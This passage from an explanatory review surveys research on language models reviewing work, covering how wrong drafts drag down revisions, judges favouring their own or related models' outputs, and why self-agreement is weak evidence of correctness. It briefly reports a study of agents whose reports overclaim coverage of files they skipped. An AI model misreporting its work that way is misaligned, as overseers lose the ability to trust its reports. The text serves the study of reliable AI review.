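Earlier studies, including *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), found that flawed reasoning in a prompt can lower accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning models avoid this when instructed to check the flawed reasoning first. They use the term "contextual drag" for the effect in which a failed attempt in the context makes similar errors more likely in the next attempt.

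The study tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two question-answering benchmarks (GPQA and MMLU-Redux), a code-reasoning test, and the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24. Each model solved the problems with no draft, with one wrong draft, and with two. The drafts were in the same message as the problem, with the hidden reasoning removed. The models were instructed to check each draft step by step, label it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas.

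To choose the problems, Cheng and colleagues ran the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) on each full set and picked the three best. They kept only problems on which those three had produced at least two right and at least two wrong answers, which left 10 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They used the three models' wrong answers as the drafts. This selection suits a study of revision, because problems that models always get right leave nothing to correct. The drops therefore apply to problems of medium difficulty for good open models and would probably be smaller on the full sets.

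On the mathematics problems, most open models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost much more on the AIME 2024 subset, falling from 51.9% without a draft to 17.5% with one wrong draft. Losses were often larger outside mathematics. One wrong draft lowered the eight open models' scores by 23 to 36 points on MMLU-Redux and by 20 to 43 points on the Game of 24.

The strongest closed models lost far less accuracy. With one wrong draft in the context, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% on the AIME 2024 subset, a difference of one run in 160, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. GPT-5 did lose about 6 points on two of the other three mathematics sets. The test was also easier for these two models, since the problems were hard for open models but not for them, and the drafts contained weaker models' mistakes. It is still unknown how much a frontier model's accuracy falls when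 the context contains its own failed attempt at a problem it finds difficult.

A wrong draft in the context can lower a model's accuracy even when another model wrote it. GPT-OSS-20B lost accuracy on all eight tasks, though it was not one of the three models that supplied drafts. Nemotron-32B, an open model from Nvidia, also lost accuracy on all eight, but it supplied drafts for every task and so probably saw some of its own. Self-attribution bias may add to the harm when a failed attempt appears in the model's own turn.

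The longer prompt does not explain why wrong drafts lowered accuracy, either. Correct drafts also lengthen the prompt, but when GPT-OSS-20B received one on the AIME 2024 subset, its accuracy rose to 73.1%.

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 51.9% to 17.5% came from the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues removed the instruction to check the draft and give a verdict, the model scored 41.3% with a wrong draft in view, so more than two thirds of the loss disappeared. Nemotron-32B did better with the instruction, scoring 49.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 39.4% without it. GPT-OSS-20B's original fall is therefore a poor guide to what a wrong draft does in general, though the model still lost over 10 points without the instruction.

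### Measuring the likeness between attempts

Lower accuracy could mean that a model is repeating the draft's mistakes or that it is making new ones. Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to compare the structure of two attempts. In this game, the player must combine four given numbers, using each once, into an expression equal to 24. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as the points where branches meet.

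Tree edit distance is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into another. As an invented example, suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the failed attempt is (6 × 4) + (3 − 2).

| Expression | Value | Distance from the failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| (6 × 4) + (3 − 2) | 25 | 0 |
| (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) | 24 | 1 |
| (2 × 6) + (3 × 4) | 24 | 4 |

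The second expression needs one change, from the plus sign to a multiplication sign. The third keeps the plus sign but needs four nodes relabelled: 6 becomes 2, 4 becomes 6, the minus sign becomes a multiplication sign, and the final 2 becomes 4. Both are correct solutions, so a small distance shows only that the new attempt closely follows the old one, not that it is wrong.

Cheng and colleagues measured how far each wrong draft was from attempts made with and without the draft in view. Attempts made with the draft in view were consistently closer to it. The prompt had invited the models to reuse sound ideas, which could have explained the similarity, but the gap remained when they removed that invitation. So the models build on the structure of the failed attempt, at least in this puzzle. Solutions in competition mathematics have no such simple tree, so the evidence there is the fall in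 accuracy.

### Why a warning is not enough

A wrong draft can lower the score in two ways. The model may mistake the draft for a correct solution and adopt its answer, or it may reject the draft and still go wrong under its influence. A reliable warning should remove the first problem, so Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly that the draft's final answer was incorrect. They also looked separately at the runs in which the model, without any warning, had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. The results for the AIME 2024 subset were:

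| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft with warning | Wrong draft, rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 25.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% | 93.3% |

The warning didn't help GPT-OSS-20B here, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with it, for unclear reasons. The scores in the last column are biased upward, because a model is more likely to reject a draft when the problem is easy or the mistake is obvious. Even so, GPT-OSS-20B scored more than 20 points lower there than it did without a draft. But Nemotron-32B did better after rejecting a draft than with no draft, so a model can learn something from a failed attempt.

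On other tasks, accepting the wrong draft seems to have been the main problem. With the warning, GPT-OSS-20B's score on the Game of 24 rose from 41.6% to 74.4%, close to the 78.3% it reached without a draft. Kamoi and colleagues had said self-correction should work on this puzzle, because anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. Evidently, a model may fail to check an answer properly even when the check is easy.

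A warning leaves the draft in the context, so the draft's steps can still influence the new solution. It also rules out only a final answer, without locating the mistake or suggesting another approach. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism, which lets a model use earlier tokens to compute the next one, encourages this partial reuse. They did not test that explanation, and Nemotron's recovery suggests that training matters too.

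Kamoi and colleagues found that models revise well when they have reliable feedback. These results differ partly because the word "incorrect" contains less information than a failed test with its error message. The baselines also differ. Studies of revision compare the new answer with the old one, while Cheng and colleagues compare it with a fresh attempt. GPT-OSS-20B corrected 17.5% of wrong drafts, which is an improvement over the drafts, but it would have got 51.9% right by starting again.

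### Rewriting, filtering and retraining

Two of the remedies tested by Cheng and colleagues change the draft before the model uses it. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to remove its mistakes, then solves the problem with the new version in view. In the second, the model plans a strategy from the problem alone, picks out the correct steps in the draft that fit it, and solves the problem with only those steps.

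Filtering was more dependable than rewriting. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.2% without a draft and 38.2% with a wrong one, under a prompt that didn't ask for a verdict. Rewriting raised the lower score to 46.9%, and filtering raised it to 54.9%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to drag during rewriting, when the model still has the whole failed attempt in its context. The strategy used for filtering comes from a context without the draft, so filtering already has some of the benefit of a fresh context.

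Both methods at least double the computation required, and neither restored full performance on every task, though they exceeded it on some. A developer could use the same computation for several independent attempts. Without a comparison at equal computation, filtering has not been shown to be better than discarding the draft.

The third remedy was training. The experimenters built 40,000 examples in which GPT-OSS-20B rejects a wrong draft and continues with a solution it had produced without seeing any draft. Another 40,000 examples taught it to reuse correct drafts. After this training, its score on the AIME 2024 subset when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but it gained only about 2 to 7 points on the other three mathematics sets. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer helped less, adding 2 to 5 points on the four sets.

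The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts, despite the examples meant to preserve that ability. On the AIME 2024 subset, its score with a correct draft fell from 73.1% to 50.6%. If half the drafts it received were correct, the trained model would average 45.6% on that subset, about the same as the untrained model's 45.3%. On each of the other three sets, it would average about 10 points lower than the untrained model. So this training is useful only if most drafts are wrong.

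Leaving the draft out takes no extra work, but it also loses the benefit of correct drafts. For GPT-OSS-20B on the AIME 2024 subset, keeping a draft that is correct with probability q gives an expected accuracy of 0.731q + 0.175(1 − q). This exceeds the model's accuracy without a draft, 0.519, only when q is above about 0.62. The threshold will differ for other models and prompts, and it may hardly matter for a robust model. If a draft has already failed a reliable test, q is zero, and there is little reason to keep the whole draft.

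### Repeated refinement and majority voting

The same figures help explain why repeated refinement can make a model's answers worse. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B solve problems without a draft, then gave it its latest answer, right or wrong, as the draft in each later round. Its accuracy declined gradually over the rounds. When they instead sampled independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

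The formula for revision gives a rough picture of the decline. With p = 0.519, k = 0.731 and c = 0.175, accuracy after one revision is

0.519 × 0.731 + 0.481 × 0.175 ≈ 0.46

A second revision lowers accuracy to about 0.43, and it eventually settles at c / (1 − k + c) ≈ 0.39. The calculation is illustrative, because k and c come from drafts by other models and it treats all the problems as equally hard. It shows that refinement can fail even when a right draft helps and revision corrects some wrong drafts, if revision spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones.

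Voting avoids this because the model makes each attempt without the others in its context. If each attempt is right 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, a majority vote of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 73.3% of the time. Real attempts by one model are less independent because the model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

Huang and colleagues had found a similar advantage for independent responses with GPT-3.5, testing debate instead of solitary refinement. Three copies of the model answered grade-school problems, read one another's answers and revised their own. Debate scored 83.0% after two rounds, which took nine responses, while a vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. A single response scored 76.7%, so debate would have looked like a clear success if that had been the only comparison.

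The case against refinement is narrower than it may appear from these comparisons. Cheng and colleagues ran the repeated loop with a model they chose because its drag was severe, and GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro might not decline at all. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as the numerical answer to a mathematics problem. Nine versions of a program will rarely be identical, so a developer needs tests or some other way to choose among them.

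### Judging a draft and writing a better one

Cheng and colleagues scored the final solutions, not the verdicts on the drafts, so contextual drag is evidence about revision. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects an artifact doesn't write a new solution, and a wrong draft's influence on a new solution may have little to do with how well the reviewer spots the mistake. In the experiment, GPT-OSS-20B often rejected a draft correctly and then failed to improve on it.

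What belongs in a fresh context depends on whether the model is reviewing work or replacing it. A reviewer has to see the artifact, including any mistakes in it, but a model writing a replacement doesn't always need the old version. Suppose a reviewer has found that a function for counting business days includes Saturdays. The user could open a new session and supply the requirements and a test with a Saturday in it, leaving out the faulty code and the reasoning behind it. Including the old function would lose much of the advantage of starting a new session.

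Starting again takes little work for one function or one competition problem. In a large program, most of the code may be right, and a rewrite would discard sound work and risk new errors. It makes more sense to remove only the faulty part, which resembles the filtering remedy and requires someone to know where the fault is.

Contextual drag could still affect a review if the reviewer re-solves the problem with the draft in view. The reviewer might then repeat the draft's mistake and appear to confirm it. Solving the problem before reading the draft could guard against this. The experiments on contextual drag make that precaution plausible, but they didn't measure whether it improves verdicts.

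## Whether models prefer their own output when the context is new

Self-preference bias could survive the move to a new session, because a model reviewing an artifact it wrote still reads its own wording. Most studies of this bias already use a fresh context and withhold the author's name, so any bias they find persists despite both precautions. Typically, the model compares its own answer to a request with someone else's, and the researchers record how often it picks its own.

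### Whether models recognise their own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether a model favours its own text because it recognises it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also contain summaries by people. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries beside another and asked either which was better or which it had written. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

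GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. To detect self-preference without rating the summaries' quality, the researchers took the scores that two models gave their own summaries against each other's and added them up. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a probability of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.5 against GPT-4's. The scores of two unbiased judges who agreed on quality would add up to 1, but these add up to 1.2. The real scores also added up to more than 1 for every pair of models, though a sum can't show which of the two is biased.

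After fine-tuning, or further training, on 500 examples of the recognition task, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Their preference for those summaries also changed. Across the fine-tuned models, recognition and preference scores rose together in roughly a straight line, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They ruled out one alternative, that fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, because judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels, and these models showed the same relationship between the two scores. The researchers found this reassuring, but it also suggests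 that something other than recognition can change both scores. Confidence is one candidate, since fine-tuning made the models more decisive in their pairwise choices and both scores are averages of confidence.

In their most direct test, they labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On XSUM, both GPT models preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset. So a stated author can affect a model's verdict, but not reliably. Khullar and colleagues found only small effects on risk ratings.

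### Familiar wording

A model could also prefer its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that models favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the text's i-th token, given the request and the earlier tokens. For example, if the tokens of a four-token answer have probabilities 0.8, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had faced two equally likely tokens at every step. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity for it.

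The data came from Chatbot Arena, a collection of dialogues in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In one dialogue, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 began by explaining that, as a language model, it can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 started with the list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the choices of six open models with those of the human voters. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, at a given difference in perplexity, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the answers. This is good evidence that those models, which were small and are now old, preferred answers because they were familiar rather than because they had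 written them. GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference in the study, was not part of this test because its perplexities were unavailable. In further tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did.

If this account is right, a new session would not remove the preference. The model should also favour text by similar models, which would make the name "self-preference" slightly misleading.

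### When the preferred answer is better

Suppose the model that wrote the business-day function compares it with another model's version and picks its own. If its version is correct and the other is faulty, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) call this legitimate self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* If its own version is the one that counts Saturdays, the preference is illegitimate. A good model will often prefer its own work legitimately, so we can infer little about bias from the raw share of votes it gives itself.

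Wataoka and colleagues tried to account for quality by using human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, a rate of 0.945. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 118 of 278 cases, a rate of 0.425. The difference, 0.520, is their bias score for GPT-4.

However, an unbiased judge can get a similar score. If GPT-4's answer is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and people pick the worse answer one time in ten, they vote for GPT-4 in 82 pairs (81 rightly and 1 wrongly) and against it in 18 (9 rightly and 9 wrongly). A perfect judge would agree with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4 and 9 of the 18 votes against it, so its bias score would be 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Much of GPT-4's 0.520 could therefore come from the quality of its answers combined with errors in the votes.

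Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare overall win rates instead. Their DBG score (from "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is

DBG = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold judgment gives them

The gold judgment, which stands in for true quality, combines the votes of three models that are not under test: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison on 500 prompts, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B's. The gold win rate was higher, at 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and its win rate above 50% is not evidence of self-preference. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so Qwen's score is hard to distinguish from zero. Llama gave its own answers a win rate of 50.0%, compared with 45.5% from the gold panel, for a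 DBG score of +4.5 points.

The panel is an imperfect substitute for human annotators. Its judgments matched theirs on 74 of 100 comparisons, though its overall win rate for the stronger model was close to theirs (66% versus 63%).

By this measure, little self-preference remains in larger models. When the pre-assistant-training versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B judged each other's answers, the larger model scored 0.4 points and the smaller one 21.6. Among Qwen2.5 assistants, the score fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Reasoning did not reliably remove the remaining self-preference. Of two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, one scored 4.8 points and the other 0.6.

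Small models may have high DBG scores largely because they judge poorly, rather than because they favour their own answers. Subtracting a gold judgment corrects for the quality of the answers but not for poor judging. A judge that chooses at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If a tiny model's answers should win 8% of the time against those of a 70-billion-parameter model, random choice produces a DBG score of 42 points.

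### A comparison with other models' wrong answers

When a task has checkable answers, researchers don't need a panel to decide which answer is better. According to Roytburg and colleagues, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, and looks at cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. In those cases, any preference the judge shows for its own answer is illegitimate by definition.

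A good deal of preference remains with this control. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the design on competition mathematics, eleven models gave their own wrong answers an average probability of between 21% and 54%. But each judge had already failed these questions, so it may be unable to tell which answer is right, and guessing at random would give 50%.

To separate inability from favouritism, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

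excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

The competing right answer stays the same in both terms. If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about equal. Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and of Chen, Wang and colleagues. Some of the results were:

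| Task | Judge | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5 72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
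| News summaries (XSUM) | GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline, and half of the experiments were no longer statistically significant. The control removed between 68% and 83% of the preference on the tasks from the DBG study (following instructions, translation and truthfulness), and all of it on the news summaries from the 2024 study of self-recognition. On those summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary. That comparison covered only 104 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which ones were inferior, so the evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence that there was no positive effect.

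The 10.4% is an average, and the effect is substantial in some larger models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the excess for Qwen2.5 rose from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Larger models were less biased in the DBG study, but the two measures average over different questions. A model that is wrong on 10% of questions and has a 20-point excess on those has an excess of only 2 points when averaged over all questions. The figure for wrong answers matters more for review, because a reviewer is supposed to catch those answers.

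The earlier study on checkable tasks reported that judges showed less self-preference when they reasoned step by step first. With the new control, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this reasoning, and Qwen models often became more biased with it.

The control may also subtract too much. If a judge favours familiar wording from any source, that preference may help another model's wrong answer too, and the subtraction then removes part of the preference's effect. The excess therefore isolates favouritism towards the judge's own answer. It does not measure all the harm of letting a model review its own work, which includes wrong answers the reviewer accepts out of confusion.

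### Accepting one's own errors

In ordinary review, the reviewer judges one artifact without a rival answer to compare it with. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six open models that read both images and text. Each model answered questions about medical images, such as which organ shows an abnormality. A fresh context of the same model then received the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

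That figure could come entirely from leniency toward all wrong answers, so Jin and colleagues had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. They collected 122,364 judgments and controlled for how lenient each reviewer was and how easily each model's mistakes were accepted in general. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a model would accept another model's wrong answer 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it would accept its own about 78% of the time, and 8.53 means about 93%.

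A second test, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, measured whether the preference was stronger for wrong answers. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model accepted its own answers than other models' answers.

| Reviewer | Extra acceptance when wrong | Extra acceptance when right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Lingshu 7B | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 |
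| HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 |

Every model in the study favoured its own errors, and on average the models favoured errors 7.1 points more than correct answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). That average difference comes from three of the six models. Of the others, one showed almost no difference and two leaned the other way.

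Jin and colleagues may have found a consistent effect where Roytburg and colleagues found little because different models often give different wrong answers. If a model mistakenly identifies the left lung as abnormal, it will tend to accept "left lung" and reject another model's mistaken "heart", even if it has no preference for its own text. Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but another of their experiments gives this explanation some support. When a model had answered a question wrongly, they had it solve the question again without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it.

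When the reviewer solved the question afresh and then compared its answer with the proposed one, it accepted about 90% of wrong answers, more than under plain review. The evidence on contextual drag had suggested that solving a problem before reading the draft might help. This precaution protects the reviewer from being misled by the draft, but it helps little if the model makes the same mistake on its own.

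Jin and colleagues had more success with narrower questions. Their method, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that the reviewer has accepted. The model answers the original question again in a fresh context. If the two answers differ, it turns the difference into a neutral question about the image, answers that question in another context without seeing either answer, and then decides which answer the observation supports. Compared with plain review, MirageCheck cut false acceptance from over 70% to 39.5%. It raised balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, from 55.5% to 61.2%, where 50% is chance. Careful use of fresh contexts can therefore make the same model a better reviewer, although these reviewers remained poor. All six models were small, and medical images were harder for such models to verify than general ones, so the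 rates are a weak guide to how a frontier model reviews code.

### Preference within model families

If familiarity drives the bias, a model should also favour related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), 12 models captioned 4,500 pictures and scored one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. The researchers rescaled each judge's scores to remove differences in strictness, then rescaled the scores each model's captions received across judges to remove differences in quality. A positive result means a judge rates a model's captions higher than the other judges do.

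Every model showed a preference for its own captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges marked the caption down, but Gemini gave it full marks.

Four of the models were built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 ratings they gave one another were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had a higher count. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reuse some of its components or training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, although they come from different companies, so family membership does not explain every preference. The rescaling makes it hard to judge the practical size of these effects, because a small disagreement looks large when the other judges nearly agree.

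The pattern also appears outside captions. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), on panels of language-model judges, cites earlier work that found family preference in written answers, including answers scored against a rubric. A model from the same family may therefore be a less independent reviewer than its different name suggests. How much a reviewer from another family helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes.

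Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining judges. A weighted average of five models had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. It agreed with human ratings slightly more than GPT-4o did on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) and less on another (59.0 against 61.5).

### Changing the style or the activations

A user who has only one model could instead try to make the artifact look less familiar. In the DBG study, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both competing answers in the same style, either attractive or humorous. With the attractive style, Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. This supports the familiarity account, since Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the rewriting changed the content very little. But a strong model's rewrite may also improve the weaker answer more than the stronger one, and a smaller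 gap in quality lowers a confused judge's DBG score without making the judge fairer.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed a judge model's internal activations. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models supplied the gold judgment. Much as Tsui did with conversational roles, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between unbiased and biased choices, then added that average to the judge's activations during new comparisons. They also tried finding the adjustment by optimisation.

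With the author's name hidden, the averaging method reversed 97% of illegitimate self-preferences, while further training reversed 49% and a reminder about the bias in the prompt reversed none. But the averaging method also reversed 87% of legitimate self-preferences, and only 23% of the judge's correct votes for GPT-3.5's summaries. A judge that always voted against itself would reverse all of its self-preferences, legitimate or not, and none of its correct votes for GPT-3.5, so much of the apparent correction is a new bias in the opposite direction. The optimised adjustment reversed fewer legitimate self-preferences (47%), but it also reversed half of the correct votes for GPT-3.5.

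Further training was less effective but did less damage, reversing 11% of legitimate self-preferences and 8% of correct votes for the other model. Several of the same researchers later worked on the control that used other models' wrong answers, and they now warn that interventions of this kind may be correcting a confusion in the judge that has little to do with which model wrote the answer.

### What a new session leaves in place

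Removing the author's name guards against the label effect that Panickssery and colleagues found on XSUM. It takes no effort and is worth doing, but it will often make no difference, because perplexity depends on the phrasing, which stays the same.

When a reviewer has only one answer to judge, favouritism is probably a smaller problem than mistakes the reviewer shares with the author. For example, both models may have learned in training the same wrong idea of how `weekday()` numbers Saturday. Rewriting the function in another style would not correct that error, but running the function on a Saturday would expose it, whichever models wrote the code and read the result.

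## Why agreement with oneself is weak evidence

If a model misunderstands how `weekday()` numbers Saturday, several fresh sessions may all approve the faulty business-day function. A user will probably trust the function more after three approvals than after one, but that extra trust is justified only if the sessions would probably have disagreed about a faulty function.

Researchers use the term "self-consistency" for three different measurements of a model's agreement with itself. The first compares several of its answers to the same question, the second compares several of its verdicts on the same artifact, and the third compares its answer with its own verdict on that answer.

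### Agreement among sampled answers

Software usually picks each token partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variation to improve accuracy in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model solve each problem 40 times and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On grade-school mathematics, PaLM 540B, a large Google model of the time, scored 74.4% with this method and 56.5% with a single answer built from the most probable token at each step.

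The method relies on wrong solutions going wrong in different ways. If they scatter over many answers while the right solutions all reach the same one, agreement is good evidence of correctness. If most of the wrong solutions reach the same wrong answer, the vote confirms it. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) describes this with a simple model in which each question has its own probability of a right answer. As the number of votes grows, the majority becomes almost certainly right when that probability is above one half and almost certainly wrong when it is below. For example, a majority of nine independent answers is right only 26.7% of the time when each has a 40% chance of being right. (When the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win with less than half the votes.)

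*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes extra samples as giving a better estimate of the model's own distribution of answers. Voting therefore removes the randomness of a single sample but keeps any mistake the model makes most of the time. Voting did better than repeated refinement in the experiments on contextual drag, but it cannot correct a confusion that came from training.

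Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model had assigned to the whole solution. The score was 74.1%, almost the same as with equal votes, because the model gave similar probabilities to all its solutions. They concluded that the model could not distinguish well between its right and wrong solutions, which is what a reviewer has to do.

### Repeatability of verdicts

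A judge's verdicts can also vary from one run to the next. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers repeatedly, and their choices flipped about 14% of the time on average. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 56%. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran each judge three times on a set of open-ended conversations. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

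Other judges are much more consistent. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of agents that had skipped some of the files they were meant to examine. It judged whether each agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage. It gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 705 of 774 records, or 91.1%.

Two conflicting verdicts on the same work show that at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't rule out error, because a judge that approves everything always agrees with itself. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models rated the same responses three times each. Llama 3 8B repeated its rating exactly in 97.3% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 92.3%, yet Qwen's ratings were closer to those of human raters. On mathematics, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement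 with the human ratings, Qwen scored 0.506 and Llama scored 0.026, which is almost no correlation.

A judge can be consistent because it is biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges that agreed with themselves almost perfectly across repeated runs (above 0.95, where 1 is perfect) but were severely biased towards one position in the prompt. A judge that always prefers the answer shown first will repeat its choice until the order changes. Rerunning the same prompt therefore makes the verdict look better founded than it is. Swapping the answers exposes the bias.

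### Agreement between answers and verdicts

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. For arithmetic, the researchers had a model produce one right and one deliberately wrong answer, then asked it to judge them. The model was consistent if it accepted the answer it had offered as right and rejected the other. The test included wrong answers because a model that always says yes would otherwise score 100%.

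GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average across five tasks where guessing would give 50%. Its consistency ranged from 95.3% on factual questions to 52.0% on a task that required the model to stay in character when an instruction conflicted with the character's beliefs.

This measure doesn't use the true answer. A model that believes 7 + 8 = 16 could label 16 right and 15 wrong, confirm both labels, and count as consistent. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca 30B, an open model, on those of its own answers and verdicts that agreed, without telling it which were correct. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%, but the accuracy of its verdicts improved by only about 6%. That small gain shows that agreement contained some information about correctness.

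For self-review to be useful, a model has to be better at recognising right answers than at producing them. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) compared how often models answered correctly with how often they picked a correct answer from their own attempts. In 54 of 56 experiments, choosing had no reliable advantage over answering. But the strongest models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, showed a small advantage on nearly every task. All of these models are old, so the result is weak evidence of how large that advantage is today.

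### What an acceptance is worth

A user who receives approved work wants to know how likely it is to be correct. That depends on three quantities: the author's accuracy p, the share a of correct work that the reviewer accepts, and the false-acceptance rate k. Suppose the author writes 100 functions. Then 100p of them are correct, and the reviewer accepts 100pa of those. The other 100(1 − p) are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 100(1 − p)k of those. The share of accepted functions that are correct is therefore

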